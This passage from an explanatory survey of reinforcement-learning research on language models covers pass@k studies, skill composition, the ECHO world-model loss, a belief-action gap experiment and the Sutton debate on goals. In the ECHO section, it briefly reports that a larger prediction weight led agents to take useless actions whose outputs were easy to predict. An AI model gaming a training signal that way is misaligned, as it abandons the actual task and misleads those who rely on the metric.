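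Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where a reward only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to specify which way to go from every position. Limited data may be enough to learn the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that satisfies it.

If this explanation is right, the indirect route should have no advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When summaries were only two words long, the indirect route gained about one percentage point at most. It brought no improvement when they scored summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. To predict this score, a reward model has to encode the reference, and a model that encodes the reference could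 output it directly. The evidence comes mostly from one kind of task, but it fits the explanation better than the alternatives they considered.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

A model that learns from its own correct answers must first produce some. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 answers have about a 15% chance of including a correct one, and if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 1.6%. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything it couldn't already do.

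*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to zero. Average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

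Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were more accurate with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original model's lead. A manual check of the 25 hardest questions it solved on another test found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

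The gain in accuracy still matters despite this result, since few users can ask for 256 answers and identify the right one. Improving existing skills can also let a model solve new problems. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, and any mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right half of the time will succeed in about one attempt in a million, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 36% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training on solvable parts lets a model construct long solutions that it previously did not have.

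Several experiments have tested whether models learn to combine skills:

- After reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown, models solved larger puzzles and ones whose solutions had unfamiliar structures, as Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, report. Some structures remained difficult.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69.4% right, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems.
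- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem required both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part solutions to problems with three to five parts, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement. The paper notes that this conflicts with other work in which models learned to combine skills without such examples.

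The choice of training problems seems to matter a lot. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improved the individual skills, but training on the individual skills alone might not be enough for the combined tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend what a model can solve, because ordinary training gets no signal from problems the model never solves.

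Access to tools may also affect whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it had to search for the film and then the director. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 at least once. After reinforcement learning on 200 problems it solved 81, and after fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same problems it solved 73.

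Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning added abilities, but the trained model solved only five questions that the original model did not, and it failed one that the original solved. Six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. The evidence of an advantage over fine-tuning is stronger, with nine questions solved only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning. The researchers' analysis also found that reinforcement learning mainly increased how often the model used strategies it already had.

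The most detailed recent evidence is from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They let an untrained 4-billion-parameter model write answers to 120 competition problems, but replaced its token wherever its first choice differed from that of a version trained by reinforcement learning. This happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy with one attempt was:

| Method | Problems solved |
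|---|---|
| Original model | 10.00% |
| Original model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.23% |
| Original model, with the trained model's tokens at about 4% of positions | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

So the original model could write most of a good solution but made the wrong choice at a few important points. With its own first choices substituted at the same positions, it reached only 14.74%, so the trained model's choices helped more than the original model's own. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that this training reduces variety.

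For short mathematical problems, most of the measured gain comes from choosing better among answers the model can already write. The evidence that models gain new abilities is stronger for problems that combine several skills, provided that the model sometimes succeeds during training. These experiments used fairly small models, so they don't show the limit of what larger models can learn from longer training.

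### ECHO: learning from the computer's responses

An agent that operates a computer gets more feedback than a final score. Each command produces an output, such as a list of files or an error message. GRPO uses these outputs as context for the next command but doesn't train the model to predict them. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add this prediction to the training loss:

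GRPO loss on the agent's actions + 0.05 × log loss on the computer's outputs

Training a language model on the results of its own actions teaches it a world model as well as a policy. The training needs no additional attempts and almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates the required probabilities. The model can also learn from failed attempts, because they still show what its commands did. This is useful because often fewer than 15% of an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts succeeded.

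Shrivastava and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 8,770 tasks in which tests at the end determined the reward. They then tested the models on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder set of 89 tasks, with five attempts at each. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 2.7% of attempts (12) with GRPO alone and 5.2% (23) with ECHO. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 5.2% (23) and 10.8% (48), respectively. ECHO roughly doubled both success rates, but the counts are small. In a version first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, ECHO hardly raised the rate on this test, from 7.6% to 7.9%, though it helped more on easier tasks.

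ECHO also improved the models' predictions of what another model's commands would do. On held-out tasks like those in training, the smaller model's log loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07, while GRPO alone barely changed it. The weight on prediction has to stay small, because raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 led some agents to take useless actions whose outputs were easy to predict.

### The gap between beliefs and actions

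An agent can know what an action will do and still choose badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues measured this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), using gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained simple classifiers to read the agent's position and other facts from the model's internal activity, and used the results to assign a probability to each possible state. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the value of each state from the agent's moves. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under these beliefs minus the expected value of the move the agent made.

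For example, suppose an agent is 70% sure it is in a place where going up is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. There is a 30% chance it is in a place where going up is worth 0 and going left is worth 1. Going up has an expected value of 1.4 and going left has 0.3, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 1.1. If the agent knew its position before choosing, it could expect 1.7. The difference of 0.3 between 1.7 and 1.4 is the value lost to uncertainty, which the measure keeps separate from the gap.

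Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned in writing first. The loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the position was harder to read from the model's activity after reasoning. The moves became more consistent with the estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs were less precise.

Both estimates are rough. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of moves in unfamiliar states after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the change could reflect a difference in scale. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved into the wall anyway.

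The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if its preference had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases if it had been at least 95%. But the model's preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned, and its answers to questions about the current state became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 of these cases. Most changes in preference therefore didn't come from correcting a mistake about the grid.

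### Do language models have goals?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token is not a real goal. In his view, a goal concerns what happens in the world, while a language model learns to predict what a person would say and doesn't learn from what happens afterwards whether saying it was a good idea. This is true of pretraining, where log loss rewards a model for reproducing people's mistakes at the rate people make them.

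One reply, which Shrivastava and colleagues quote from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that produced it. People write for reasons, so a model that predicts their text has to represent their goals. But it learns to represent many different goals, and nothing in that training makes it adopt any of them. The experiment with "Alright" fits this description. That one word made the original model noticeably more accurate, which suggests that the model could write like a more careful solver but did not do so by default.

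Patel replied that pretraining gives a model a useful starting point for learning from experience. Sutton objected that knowledge requires a ground truth. Checkable rewards provide a ground truth, at least in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn from them because pretraining had already brought its accuracy to 15.6%. Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning failed when the starting model couldn't produce answers that a program could score. A person chose the reward in each case, but that is also true of AlphaZero and most other reinforcement learning systems.

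Sutton's argument is therefore much stronger against pretraining alone than against agents that have also learned from rewards. Such agents do behave as if they had goals, though not consistently. At the points where Okcu and colleagues checked gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, its preferred move was one of the best available 76.7% of the time, yet it sometimes walked into walls it had correctly described. The leading agents of late 2026 are far more capable than this model, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. Their success on long tasks is evidence that language models can pursue goals, but not that they acquired those goals through prediction alone.

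Sutton also wants agents to keep learning from ordinary use, when nobody is scoring the results. Shrivastava and colleagues tried a version of this by turning off the rewards and training an ECHO agent only to predict the computer's outputs. After up to 100 updates, its success rate rose by 10 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 points on another set, once the researchers removed attempts that contained invalid commands. On a third set it fell by 3.9 points. They suspect it fell because the outputs in those tasks were less relevant to the choices that mattered.
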